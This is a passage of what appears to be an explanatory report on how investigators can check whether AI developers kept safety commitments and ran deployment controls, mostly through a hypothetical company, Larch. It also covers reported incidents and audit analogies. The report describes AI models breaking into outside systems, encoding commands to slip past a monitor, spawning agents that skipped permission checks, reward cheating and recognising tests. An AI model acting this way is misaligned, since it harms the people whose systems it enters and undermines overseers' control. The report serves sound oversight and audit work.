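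*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes what followed. On 3 April a Google manager said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". On 9 April a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before releasing it. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to external testers but did not name them.

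*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the card was six pages long and that a longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the testers. Google later told *Time* that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

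The public could use the model for three weeks before Google published any safety results, and the first model card omitted external testing. This doesn't prove that Google skipped its own tests. Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends partly on whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access. Adopting that definition would settle the question for future models.

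Other companies published less. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card but said it had evaluated the model internally (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A missing report is weak evidence that a company did no testing. Dated test logs would settle the question, and the company could show them to a regulator without publishing them.

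The dispute over Grok Code Fast 1 is unusual because xAI published both the limit on dishonesty and the score that exceeded it. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* credits the watchdog AI Lab Watch with noticing the conflict. Gallagher adds that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% against the limit of 50%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, which is larger than that one-point margin, so an examiner should repeat the test when a score is this close to the limit and ask how many times xAI ran it.

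The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's unpublished risk assessments is based on the company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which said OpenAI would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and it had published results under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. A regulator could ask OpenAI which tier it assigned to each model and when. The dispute would be about publication if OpenAI had assigned the tiers before release; otherwise, OpenAI would have departed from its own framework.

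### Scores for earlier voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They answered the questions for each company using what it had published by 31 December 2024.

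The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The scores can also be too high, because the researchers used only the companies' own documents and could not check whether they were true. The scores can help an investigator decide which records to request first, but they are too old to show what a company was doing at the time of an incident in 2026.

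### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road. In 2013, in a study commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary American roads. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment and driving conditions were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

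Volkswagen blamed the high emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the problem. California's regulators tested the repaired cars in 2015 and still found high emissions on the road. They also changed the laboratory test to repeat one part many times, and the emissions rose as the test went on. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully controlled emissions only during the test.

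An examiner can compare an AI model's behaviour in the same way. For Larch, the examiner would rewrite the 500 hacking requests to look like ordinary customers' messages and send them through ordinary accounts. If the model refused 98% of the originals but only 80% of the disguised versions, Larch's published score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. The examiner should also search Larch's code for any rule that treats testers' accounts differently.

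But a difference would be weaker evidence of deceit than it was against Volkswagen, whose engineers had written the rule that detected the test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and a model can learn to do this in training without anyone at the company intending it. The rewritten requests might also be harder to recognise as harmful, so the examiner would need people to confirm that they ask for the same thing as the originals.

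Test results are also easier to compare with real-world behavior for cars than for AI models. The law set one limit for nitrogen oxides, and the same kind of measurement worked in the laboratory and on the road. No single number measures how safely a model behaves across millions of conversations, most of which are private. A developer can also change a hosted model overnight, while a car sold in 2013 kept its original software unless someone updated it. The West Virginia researchers could test a Passat without Volkswagen's permission, but nobody outside OpenAI could have bought access to the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

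## Checking whether deployment controls were operating

Once a model is in use, its developer relies on filters, monitors and human reviewers to prevent the harm it could still cause. Financial auditors have long tested similar controls, such as a rule that two managers must approve every large payment. Auditors mostly want to know whether a control worked reliably over a period, but someone investigating an incident also has to know whether it worked at a particular moment.

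### Design and operation

The American standard for testing a control's design and operating effectiveness is the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, issued by the regulator that oversees the auditors of public companies. An auditor who follows it also checks that the people running the control have the competence and authority to do so. For an AI developer's controls, the questions might be:

| Control | Design | Operation |
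|---|---|---|
| Filter | Does it block harmful requests, including disguised ones? | Did every request pass through it, at the promised threshold? |
| Monitor | Does it detect a staged attack early enough for someone to stop it? | Did it run the whole time, and did its alerts reach anyone? |
| Human review | Do reviewers have the time, information and authority to stop a session? | Did a qualified person read each alert in time and act on it? |

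The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records, and performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself, so if Larch's head of security says the monitor ran all month, the examiner still needs the log.

### Testing a month of Larch's monitor

Larch promised to monitor every customer session in which its model could use the internet, so the examiner needs a list of all those sessions for the month. The examiner takes the list from Larch's billing records, which show 120,000 sessions, because the monitor's own log would leave out any session the monitor missed. Billing records may omit free trials, so the examiner also picks connections from the network gateway's log and checks that each one belongs to a session on the list.

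The examiner then looks up all 120,000 sessions in the monitor's log. A computer can do this in minutes, so there is no reason to sample. Suppose 1,100 sessions have no entry. Of these, 600 took place on Saturday night while the monitor was off. The other 500 belong to a single customer, whom an engineer had exempted from monitoring in the spring for a speed test. The engineer never removed the exemption.

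An entry shows that the monitor started, but the monitor may have read only part of the session. Checking this takes a person several minutes per session, so the examiner, not Larch, should draw a random sample from the 118,900 sessions. For each session in the sample, the examiner compares the transcript with what the monitor received and confirms the monitor's version and threshold. If the score crossed the threshold, the examiner also checks that the session ended.

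If Larch can't find a transcript, the examiner counts that session as a failure and doesn't replace it with another. Otherwise a company could improve its result by losing records. The examiner also looks for the cause of each failure and for other sessions with the same cause. After finding the exempted customer, for example, the examiner should search for every other exemption.

Under the PCAOB standard, a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation. An auditor might therefore accept a monitor that missed 0.9% of sessions, depending on which ones it missed. But Larch promised to monitor every session, and any one of the 1,100 missed sessions shows that it didn't.

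### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the examiner checks n randomly chosen sessions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 59 clean sessions the limit is just under 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.0485. For 299 clean sessions it is just under 1%, and the examiner would need 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. One failure among 59 sessions raises the limit to about 7.8%, and the examiner would then need a total of 93 sessions with no further failures to bring it back below 5%.

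Even a good result can miss many failures, since a failure rate just under 1% could still mean almost 1,200 of Larch's sessions. Failures that happen together are also easy to miss. If the examiner had sampled from the billing list without first comparing it with the log, a sample of 59 sessions would have had a 74% chance of missing all 600 sessions from Saturday night, and a sample of 299 would have had a 22% chance. Sampling nights, weekends and each software version separately reduces this problem.

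Rare failures are much harder to find by random sampling. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, models had this unintended internet access 141,006 times. If each incident was a single test run, a random sample of 299 runs would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of the three. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to check about 89,000 runs.

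Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It found the three incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look back through its records.

The arithmetic is also valid only if failures are unrelated to what anyone is trying to achieve. An attacker looks for an input that a control misses and uses it where it does the most damage. The model that broke into the hospital had encoded its commands, and checking thousands of ordinary sessions would not show how the monitor handles them.

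The examiner has to investigate the incident separately from the sample, because a clean sample can't show that the monitor worked on the hospital session. The examiner is looking at that session because something went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often the monitor fails. Collections of known incidents have the same limitation. For example, the cases of Claude misuse that Anthropic selected and published in September 2026 can't be used to calculate how often Anthropic's safeguards fail.

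### Rebuilding the control and replaying the session

An auditor giving a year-end opinion on a company's controls can often ignore a control that the company replaced in the summer, but an investigator may need to examine that old version. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

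For Larch, the examiner could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the time of the break-in by comparing Larch's clock with the hospital's.
2. Start from a backup or the current settings, and use the change history to restore the monitor, its threshold and its exemptions as they stood that evening.
3. Feed the rebuilt monitor a few hundred sessions from before nine o'clock, when the original was still running, and compare its scores with those in the log. If they differ, something is missing from the rebuild.
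4. Replay the hospital session on an isolated computer, giving the monitor the recorded commands and responses in their original order. If the monitor is itself an AI model, repeat this many times, because its answers may vary.

The engineer had switched the monitor off to install an update, so two versions are available. The older version would have been running during the hospital session if the engineer had waited. The updated version, which started on Sunday morning, might detect the encoded commands, but that would only show that Larch had since improved its monitor.

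Real controls also change in this way. After launching its Fable 5 model, Anthropic retrained the model's biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests.

The rebuild must also include the software around the control. When xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, the company traced the problem to a change in "an upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The change had added discarded instructions to the ones Grok was following. An investigator who restored only the model and its current system prompt might not have reproduced the behaviour.

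A successful replay shows what the control would have done with the session, but not that the control was on. Larch's old monitor could have caught the attack in every replay and still have been off at 11 p.m. Only records from that night, such as the monitor's own entries or the gateway's record of traffic sent to it, can show whether it was on. The monitor may also have been running but overloaded, so that it failed to finish checking long sessions that it handles easily in lab tests with little traffic.

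A replay also becomes less informative after the first command the monitor blocks. The recorded model carried on because nothing stopped it. If the monitor had rejected that command without ending the session, the model might have given up or tried another route, and the recording can't show which.

### Controls that did not cover everything

In the few incidents that companies have described in detail, the most common problem is that the control ran on some traffic but the company had left out certain users, tests or internal systems.

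The largest known example comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic has filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped someone seeking to make even a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

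The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Even a very large sample from the filter's log would have contained none of this traffic. To find it, an auditor would have had to start from a list of everything people sent to the models, as with Larch's billing records.

Anthropic publicly listed real-time filters, offline monitoring and access controls in its May 2025 safeguards plan, and again in its February 2026 risk report, when the gap was still open. It now says that it did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in the February report, and has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". To decide whether Anthropic broke a promise, an examiner would have to establish whether the wording covered contractors or only customers.

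After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's teams produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

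This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. By the formula above, 30 clean transcripts give an upper limit of 9.5%, so up to about 35 of the 378 could have been concerning. Anthropic also wrote that a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, where dangerous questions would have looked like part of the work. Reading all 378 would have been a modest task. An examiner would also want to read a random sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't mark, to estimate how many concerning ones it missed.

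In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them unauthorized access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biology filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been possible for several weeks by then. An examiner should measure time to detection separately from time to containment, because Anthropic responded quickly only after failing to detect the problem itself.

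Internal use can fall outside a control too. Mowshowitz describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't monitoring that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, and old instructions allowed them to skip permission checks. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The company said its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal monitoring also had gaps in coverage.

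Tests are a particularly common exception, because developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's models were also intentionally running without cybersecurity safeguards in the July incidents. This can be reasonable, but something else then has to contain the model. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on the setup of the test environment as its single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. If they save each result, an investigator will have a dated record to check.

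Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits cover the whole company, including internal deployment, not just its public products. An investigator applying this would list every way of reaching a model and ask which controls apply to each. A developer that wrote about safeguards on "our models" may have meant only the service it sells.

### Alerts that people dismissed

A monitor can cover everything and still fail if the people who receive its alerts don't act on them. OpenAI's on-call staff did not act on the alerts they received on 27 June. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its training. Automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, including some that rewarded models for cheating, but human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. The flawed environments then stayed in use longer than they should have.

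To test human review, an examiner can give a random sample of dismissed alerts to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided, then look in detail at any the second reviewer would have escalated. The examiner can also check how long reviewers spent on each alert. A reviewer who closed 200 alerts in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each and probably didn't read them.

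The examiner should also find out what the reviewers were allowed to do. A reviewer who could only email a manager at midnight lacked the authority that the PCAOB standard requires. In that case the control's design was at fault, even if the reviewer read every alert promptly.

### What company reports let outsiders check

Outsiders could check much of xAI's account of the Grok incident because Grok's replies were public and dated. xAI wrote that the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 and ran for 16 hours. If replies like the ones xAI blamed on the update had appeared earlier, the update could not have been the whole cause.

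A second possible cause was a change to Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". After the incident, xAI published Grok's new system prompt, so anyone could compare the wording. But a published prompt doesn't prove which instructions a running system has loaded, and by xAI's own account, Grok had been following instructions it should no longer have had.

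Anthropic's disclosures contain far more detail, but outsiders can check less of it. Nobody outside the company can count the 133 million exchanges or reread the 62 transcripts. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's successive statements. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected it to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. A customer who read only the original might have believed the testing covered more than it did.

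Outsiders can check a control more easily when users can see it working. Anthropic disclosed in a system card that Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. When a control is hidden like this, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the control caused it or the model did badly. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). A visible refusal in a customer's saved conversation is evidence that the control was on at that time, and the developer can't delete the customer's copy.

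Anthropic also tried checking its August report internally by giving a Claude model access to staff messages, documents and code, and asking whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. According to The Next Web, the model's output described the section on misalignment as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms, which give an investigator something specific to request. But this was not an independent review, because Anthropic made the model, chose its task and controlled its access.

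Outside reviewers have looked at only part of this. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report, but the missing filters concerned biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it. Anthropic also planned an independent review of the July incidents with METR. To test whether the three reported incidents were the only ones, METR would need a complete list of the evaluations, including those that outside partners ran on their own computers.

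## What earlier audits and compliance disputes teach

A developer under investigation will often offer an audit report from before the incident. The report can save an investigator weeks of work, but it rarely shows that a safeguard was running on the day of the incident. The payment-card industry has long argued over companies that passed an audit and then suffered a breach. American health regulators, state legislatures and prosecutors have since adopted other ways to give companies credit for safeguards they can prove, after an incident, were in place.

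### What a clean report covers

Many technology companies hold a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses their controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. A Type II report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively. It also lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

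If Larch had a clean Type I report from two months before the hospital break-in, it would show that the monitor existed and was sensibly designed on that date. A Type II report for the preceding six months would show that the monitor generally worked in those months. Only a report whose period included the Saturday could provide evidence about that night, and an auditor who checked a small sample of sessions could easily have missed that night's. Companies often cover the gap between audits with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed. No auditor vouches for that letter, so the examiner has to check it like any other company claim.

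An old audit report is still useful because the examiner can compare its description of the monitor with Saturday's settings. Any exception it lists is a weakness that managers had been told about. The auditor's working papers may also contain copies of logs that Larch has since deleted.

The examiner also has to check what an audit report covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports, but these cover matters such as the security of customers' data and don't establish that either company tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

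A clean report may also concern procedure rather than results. If Larch promised that a safety committee would approve every release, a reviewer of procedure checks that the committee met and signed in time. Larch would pass even if the committee had approved a monitor that couldn't read encoded commands, because checking the result would require testing the monitor.

### Proposals for reviewing AI developers

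Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, discuss how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. They suggest three versions of a compliance review:

- **Minimalist:** One of the Big Four accounting firms reads high-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the commitments as written. The company announces only that a review took place, and decides for itself when to have another.
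- **More ambitious:** The accounting firm brings in an AI evaluation organisation. Together they also read internal reports, interview staff and check a short list of controls every year. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas.
- **Comprehensive:** The reviewers add system logs, evaluation results and tests of their own, and work from a detailed list of controls. The company publishes a summary and gives customers and government bodies a fuller version in confidence.

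The minimalist version would be of little use after an incident. Board minutes might show that Larch's directors had approved the monitor, but not that an engineer had exempted a customer from it. Homewood and colleagues nevertheless think leading developers could manage either of the first two versions for a first review.

Reviews can also give false results, since a reviewer who wants to keep a client has a reason to pass it. Employees may avoid mentioning a known danger because a review that records it could later help someone prove negligence. An investigator therefore shouldn't read silence in an old review as evidence that nobody had concerns.

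Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit of an AI developer. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Auditor's work | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, testing one system with a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
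| 2: moderate | Months, with staff interviews, decision records and samples of testing logs | Problems in anything outside the sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine any area | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

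In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first of the four levels was immediately achievable. They expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought the other two might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

The third column is the most useful for an investigator. A Level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and checks that the audited model is the one customers use, which would be good evidence that the company kept an evaluation commitment. But neither a Level 1 nor a Level 2 audit would reliably have found the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running. A Level 1 auditor would probably have tested the public service, and a Level 2 auditor could have found those platforms only if the sample included them.

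Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and to withdraw the finding when an assumption stops being true. If Larch's auditor had written that the finding held only while every session passed through the monitor, it would have lapsed in the spring, when the engineer exempted a customer. Nobody could then have cited it after the break-in.

### Reviews that developers have had

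As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have published an independent opinion on whether it followed its whole safety framework. Homewood and colleagues wrote that Anthropic and G42 had promised compliance reviews.

In late 2025, Anthropic's policy provided for a third-party review about once a year, limited to the policy's main procedural commitments. That limit remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and calls for the review to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time without checking whether the report's conclusions were right.

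The policy separately requires Anthropic to get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewer.

METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, the veto weakens such reviews as a group, because the public would never see the ones that a company blocked.

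For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact that information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a disagreement it would not have raised in a review limited to procedure.

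Anthropic had broadened METR's access by 15 October, before METR published either review, although Jurkovic and colleagues worked under the earlier terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), adds that six METR staff have joined and that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto publication. Two days before the announcement, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that both companies had sought editorial restrictions when negotiating with auditors. OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

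OpenAI and Apollo Research disagree about the scope of an outside assessment in which Apollo was to examine whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. The written agreement and Apollo's access requests would help settle the dispute. If Apollo's description is accurate, a clean result would be little evidence about any other OpenAI model.

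Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House they will hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so some auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against.

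State law will eventually require more. Once the Illinois audit requirement begins in 2028, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California has created a register of AI auditors and barred anyone not on it from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

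### Breached companies that had passed payment-card audits

Companies that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the major card networks created. Large companies hire an assessor every year to confirm that they comply. After a suspected breach, the card networks can require the company to hire a forensic investigator from an approved list. The company pays the investigator, who reports the findings to the card networks.

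The investigator works out how the intruders got in, which requirements the company wasn't meeting at the time, and whether each failure contributed to the breach. A lot of money can depend on the answers, because the card networks may recover the costs of fraud and replacement cards through the company's bank if the company wasn't complying.

In March 2009 Ellen Richey, Visa's head of risk, said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon, whose staff both assess companies and investigate breaches, made the same claim in 2015 about ten years of its own investigations. Yet some of the best-known victims had recently passed their assessments.

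Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, passed a security compliance assessment in April 2008. Intruders had entered its corporate network in late 2007 through a flaw in a web application. They took about six months to reach the payment network, where they stole data on about 130 million cards. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009, and Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies in March. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, complained that years of assessments had been worthless because they had never found the flaw.

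Target passed a compliance assessment of its payment systems in September 2013. Two months later, intruders used a contractor's stolen password to enter its network, and then stole about 40 million card numbers. Target's security software raised alerts, but staff didn't act on them in time. Target told investors that an assessor had found its payment systems compliant that autumn, but that it expected the card networks' investigator to claim otherwise.

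Critics object that an investigator who knows about a breach will always find a fault. The standard contains more than 200 detailed requirements, and a company must meet all of them all the time. Suppose there are 250, and a careful company meets each one 99.5% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that it meets every requirement on a given day is

0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29

An investigator who picked a random day would therefore find at least one failure 71% of the time, even without a breach. This is close to Verizon's 2015 finding that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

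Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a precaution. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay a bridge operator to guard against a winter flood, and 24% said it should. They told other participants that a flood had happened, and 57% of that group found the city negligent for not paying the operator.

The card industry replies that an assessment describes a company only at the time it is assessed, and that many companies let their controls lapse once the assessor leaves. An assessor also works from samples and from what the company discloses, while a forensic investigator can trace the intruder's route. Verizon also reported that breached companies met fewer of the requirements than other companies it had assessed, which suggests that compliance offers some protection.

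Both sides are partly right. Assessments do go out of date, and a forensic investigator often has better evidence than the assessor had. But the claim that no breached company was compliant means little when most unbreached companies would fail the same inspection. The claim is also hard to disprove, because the card networks set the rules for what counts as compliance and who investigates.

After intruders stole card data from the network of the retailer Genesco, Visa collected more than $13 million from Genesco's banks, which passed the cost on to Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that it had complied with the payment card industry's security standard. The intruders had captured card data on its way to the banks, where Genesco said the standard did not require encryption. The parties settled, so no court decided whether Genesco was right. If it was, the fault lay in the standard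 rather than in Genesco's compliance with it.

An investigator can reduce the effect of hindsight by asking whether each failure contributed to the harm, and by having someone apply the same checks to ordinary days. Larch's examiner could give a second reviewer the monitor's settings and exemptions for ten nights, including the night of the break-in, without saying which night that was. If the reviewer finds similar faults on all ten, the faults show that Larch was generally careless but don't explain the break-in.

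### Laws that credit safeguards proved afterwards

American health-data law rewards a company that can show it had good security. Under a 2021 amendment to the HITECH Act, the federal health department must consider whether a company had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If it did, the department can reduce a fine, end an audit early or agree to lighter remedies. The department can't use a lack of these practices as a reason to increase a fine.

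The department has explained that written policies are not enough. The company must show that it used the practices throughout the organisation for the whole period, which is much closer to a Type II report than a Type I. But the act does not specify when the 12 months end. If they are counted back from the department's decision rather than from the breach, a company could get credit for security it added after losing the data.

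Several US states give companies some protection in lawsuits over stolen personal data. Ohio's 2018 law gives a company a defence against some claims if it can prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably follows a recognised standard. Utah has a similar defence, but it isn't available to a company that knew of a threat, failed to respond in reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Connecticut's protection removes only punitive damages and doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

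These laws don't cover an AI developer whose model breaks into someone else's computer. A legislature could adapt them, but safety frameworks vary far more than security standards do, so letting developers defend themselves by showing they followed their own frameworks would favour the developer that had promised least.

The US Justice Department takes a less mechanical approach when it decides whether to charge a company and how severely to treat it. Under its guidance, of which most lawyers cite the September 2024 revision, prosecutors assess whether a compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. They consider the programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision, so later improvements count without hiding how things stood before.

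The guidance states that misconduct does not prove a programme was ineffective. Prosecutors ask how the company discovered the misconduct, what caused it, and whether earlier audits or complaints had given the company a chance to find it. Since 2024 they have also asked how a company monitors the AI systems it uses.

These questions suit an AI investigation better than the card networks' all-or-nothing standard because they help distinguish an isolated failure from a programme that was never put into practice. But prosecutors have wide discretion, so they could treat two companies with similar records differently.

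### Judging a departure

Almost any thorough investigation will find that a developer departed from its promises in some way. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found several departures (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these departures posed minimal risk and then extended the deadline to six months.

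The card disputes and the legal rules suggest five tests for how much a departure matters. The table applies them to the late evaluations, to Larch's overnight gap and to Anthropic's missing filters.

| Test | Anthropic's late evaluations | Larch's monitor on Saturday night | Anthropic's missing filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large was it? | One round of evaluations | 600 of the month's 120,000 sessions | All traffic on the contractor platforms, about 133 million exchanges |
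| How long did it last? | Three days | One night | Eleven months |
| Who knew? | The teams running the tests | The engineer, and perhaps a manager | Internal messages would have to show who knew before April 2026 |
| Did anyone approve it? | Records of the decision to delay would show | The change record would show | Records of who applied the flag would show |
| Did it matter to the harm? | Anthropic reported no harm | No, because the monitor missed the attack when replayed | Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse |

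How large an exemption looks depends on what the examiner compares it with. Larch exempted 500 sessions for its speed test, which were 0.4% of the month's total but 100% of one customer's sessions. If the promise was to protect each customer, the 100% figure is the right one.

The length of a gap in a safeguard indicates how well the company checks itself. One poor decision can cause an overnight gap, but if the gap lasts eleven months, every check in that time missed it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about its filters, writing that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. An investigator should treat a long gap as a reason to widen the search.

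To establish who knew, the examiner needs dated messages and alerts, and should ask what each person understood at the time. The engineer at Larch knew that the monitor was off, but may not have known that customers' sessions would continue without it. If a manager had been warned that they would and left the monitor off, the departure would be much more serious, even though the log would look the same.

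An approval helps the company if someone with authority gave it beforehand, wrote down the reason, set an end date and arranged another safeguard in the meantime. Larch, for example, could have paused internet access during the update. But an approval can also count against a company, because it shows its leaders chose to break a promise. An approval dated after the incident is especially suspect.

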